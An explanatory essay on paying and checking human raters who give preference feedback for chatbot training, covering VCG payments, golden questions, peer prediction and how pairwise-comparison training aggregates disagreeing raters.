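Suppose three raters must share one of two chatbots. The first would pay up to $6 to have chatbot 1, and the others would pay up to $2 and $3 to have chatbot 2. Chatbot 1 wins by $6 to $5, and the first rater pays $5, the amount the others lose by not getting chatbot 2. Claiming $100 would change neither the result nor the charge. If chatbot 1 were worth only $4 to the first rater, it would still win if the rater claimed $6, but the rater would pay $5 for something worth $4.

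*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) computes such payments from pairwise comparisons. It studies an electricity planner that pays households to shift their heating and cooling. The planner asks each household to make K comparisons, chosen to be as informative as possible, and estimates the household's costs by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. It then uses these estimates to choose a plan and set the payments.

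With probability at least 1 − δ, a household can gain by lying no more than an amount of the order of

d · √(log(1/δ)/K)

where d is again the number of features. If the planner keeps learning over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithms. The average gain per round therefore shrinks, though halving its bound takes eight times as many rounds.

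In simulations with 1,000 comparisons per household, one household overstated its cost parameters by 0.2, when true values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The household gained up to 22 cents when the planner paid the costs that households reported, but at most 1 cent under VCG.

The bounds assume that costs are linear in known features and that everyone values money in the same simple way. Each household also needs an option with zero cost, because comparisons alone don't determine the level of its costs. The hardest assumption to meet with chatbot raters is that the planner knows how noisy each person's choices are. Without that knowledge, the planner would mistake a careful rater with little at stake for someone with a great deal at stake, and would set the wrong payments.

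VCG can also cost the organiser money, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them often impractical. VCG also wouldn't suit raters who apply written guidelines, because it takes the raters' own interests into account. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies how to weight workers over time so that honest ones gain more influence or pay than those who misreport.

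### Paying raters to read

Unlike raters who want to steer a chatbot, many raters just want to finish quickly and have little reason to read its answers. Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) can't see how hard a worker (the agent) is trying and has to base pay on imperfect evidence.

A developer can check raters' attention by hiding golden questions, whose answers it already knows, among the ordinary ones and paying a bonus to raters who do well on them. If a rater's attention were fixed and comfortably above the pass mark, the chance of wrongly failing them would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* shows that this doesn't happen when raters adjust their attention to the test, because once careful raters are almost certain to pass, they can relax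 until they are only just above the mark. The developer therefore has to set the mark close to the level of attention it wants, so even raters at that level sometimes fail.

As a result, the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 to 400 golden questions reduces it by a factor of about 2.3. The developer has to compensate raters for the remaining variance because people dislike uncertain pay.

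Paying raters in proportion to the share of checks they pass works better than an all-or-nothing bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each contract with what an employer could achieve if it observed raters' attention directly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√(n log n) under the all-or-nothing bonus and as 1/n under proportional pay, and no contract's shortfall can shrink faster than 1/n.

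Checking a rater against an expert takes a lot of work because people legitimately disagree about many pairs. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an employer would need to check 100 to 500 of a rater's answers to assess that rater reliably. For a rater who judges 1,000 pairs a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's answers, so it might make as much sense to pay experts to do the rating.

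The team recommends showing some pairs twice and counting how often the rater repeats their choice. If a rater pays attention to a share η of pairs and an attentive rater reverses a choice with probability δ/2, then

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats 95% of choices, and one who is attentive 80% of the time repeats 86%. Checking whether raters repeat their choices may be a good way to find tired ones, but I wouldn't pay for it, because someone who always picks the longer answer would pass too.

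Golden questions avoid that problem if their answers don't follow such a simple rule. They should have clear answers and look like the other questions. The golden-questions paper proposes choosing the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, then having experts check them. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident. Without the expert check, raters might be rewarded for repeating the existing model's mistakes.

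In an experiment with 90 raters, golden questions separated accurate from inaccurate raters better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". This shows that golden questions are useful for finding careful raters, but it doesn't show how much a bonus would improve anyone's work.

### Paying for agreement with other raters

No expert can supply the correct answer to whether a birthday poem is good, so a developer can't pay raters for matching it. Paying them for agreeing with each other would reward guessing the majority opinion. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture but does better to label it "lynx". Similarly, a pharmacist who expects the other raters to miss a drug interaction would do better to ignore it when rating.

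Peer prediction is meant to correct for this. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses each rater's report to predict another's, and pays the first rater according to how good the prediction is. Suppose a poem is equally likely to be good or poor, and raters think it meets the standard 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is poor. The developer can then calculate that the probability of another rater saying yes is 71% after one rater's honest yes and 54% after an honest no.

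A rater who thinks the answer is no would therefore match the other rater more often by saying yes. One payment rule that removes this incentive is

payment = log(probability that the rater's report gave to the other rater's actual report)

If that rater honestly says no, the expected payment is

0.54 · log 0.54 + 0.46 · log 0.46 = −0.69

If they say yes, it is

0.54 · log 0.71 + 0.46 · log 0.29 = −0.75

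A rater earns more on average by answering honestly, as long as the other rater is honest. The developer can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to make reading worthwhile. The multiplier has to be large, because when the other rater is honest, reading the poem raises the expected payment by only 0.024 units compared with saying yes without reading. If reading takes 33 cents' worth of the rater's time, each unit has to be worth about $14, and the payment for one poem then varies by about $12.

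A larger problem is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. Suppose every rater says yes without reading. Each receives log 0.71, or −0.34, and one who switched to no would receive log 0.54, or −0.62. Nobody has a reason to switch, and everyone scores higher than the −0.63 that honest raters average. Threshold questions don't solve this. A developer might notice raters who say yes at every t, but raters could all agree to say yes whenever t is below 0.5 and no otherwise, and their answers would still contain no information about the poem.

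Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a peer-agreement method for pairwise feedback. They hope to prove that it has a property they call "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", but have not yet done so.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding reports that nobody can check and found sparse, weak evidence that they work, mainly because participants can't follow the rules. In one of the more promising experiments, which involved 1,284 people, those who earned more for predicting what a group of expert forecasters would say made more accurate forecasts than those who were simply asked. These methods also generally assume that respondents don't care how their reports are used, so they don't address the case of the supplement seller. When the developer can check even a few answers, Lehmann thinks it is better to pay for accuracy.

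### What happens when honest raters disagree?

The form of the question affects whose preferences count, even if every rater is honest and careful. Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this average the Borda count, after a voting rule.

The paper illustrates the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose also that each possible answer has a value.

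| Answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| General encouragement | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Pell Grant information | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Honest ratings would rank the grant information first, but comparisons rank it last because they measure how many students prefer each answer, not how much students need it. Threshold questions with evenly drawn thresholds would give the same order as ratings if the scale means the same thing to everyone. A money scale may not meet this condition, because low-income students can't afford to pay as much as others for information they badly need.

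An answer that a majority prefers to every alternative can also lose under the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters rank three poems in the order funny, gentle, plain, and 40% rank them gentle, plain, funny. The funny poem beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The gentle poem beats the funny one only 40% of the time but always beats the plain one, so it wins with 0.7.

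This gives raters another reason to lie. If half of those who like the funny poem falsely choose the plain poem over the gentle one, the gentle poem's count falls to 0.55 and the funny poem wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests, among other defenses, rules that always choose an answer if it beats every other one, as the funny poem does, because such rules are harder to manipulate.

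Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which preserves disagreement by giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single average. They tested it on a mix of judgements, some favoring helpful answers and others favoring refusals of harmful requests, and it detected the conflict. Penalizing answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favor the harmful answers that users get by tricking a chatbot. But the same penalty would count against the Pell Grant information, which also divides people, so a wide range is better used to find out who disagrees and why.

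Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, adjust the training loss instead. If a out of n judgements favor one answer, they calculate

m = |a − n/2| / (n/2)

and require a larger gap between the two scores when m is larger. A unanimous choice gives m = 1, and an even split gives m = 0. Since most datasets have one human judgement per pair, they had a language model judge each pair ten times. They tested the reward model on 150 pairs for which three people had estimated how ten others would vote. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation with those estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

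Ten replies from one language model may not vary the way ten people's opinions do. Even with real people, m would measure only how evenly they split, not how much the minority cares.
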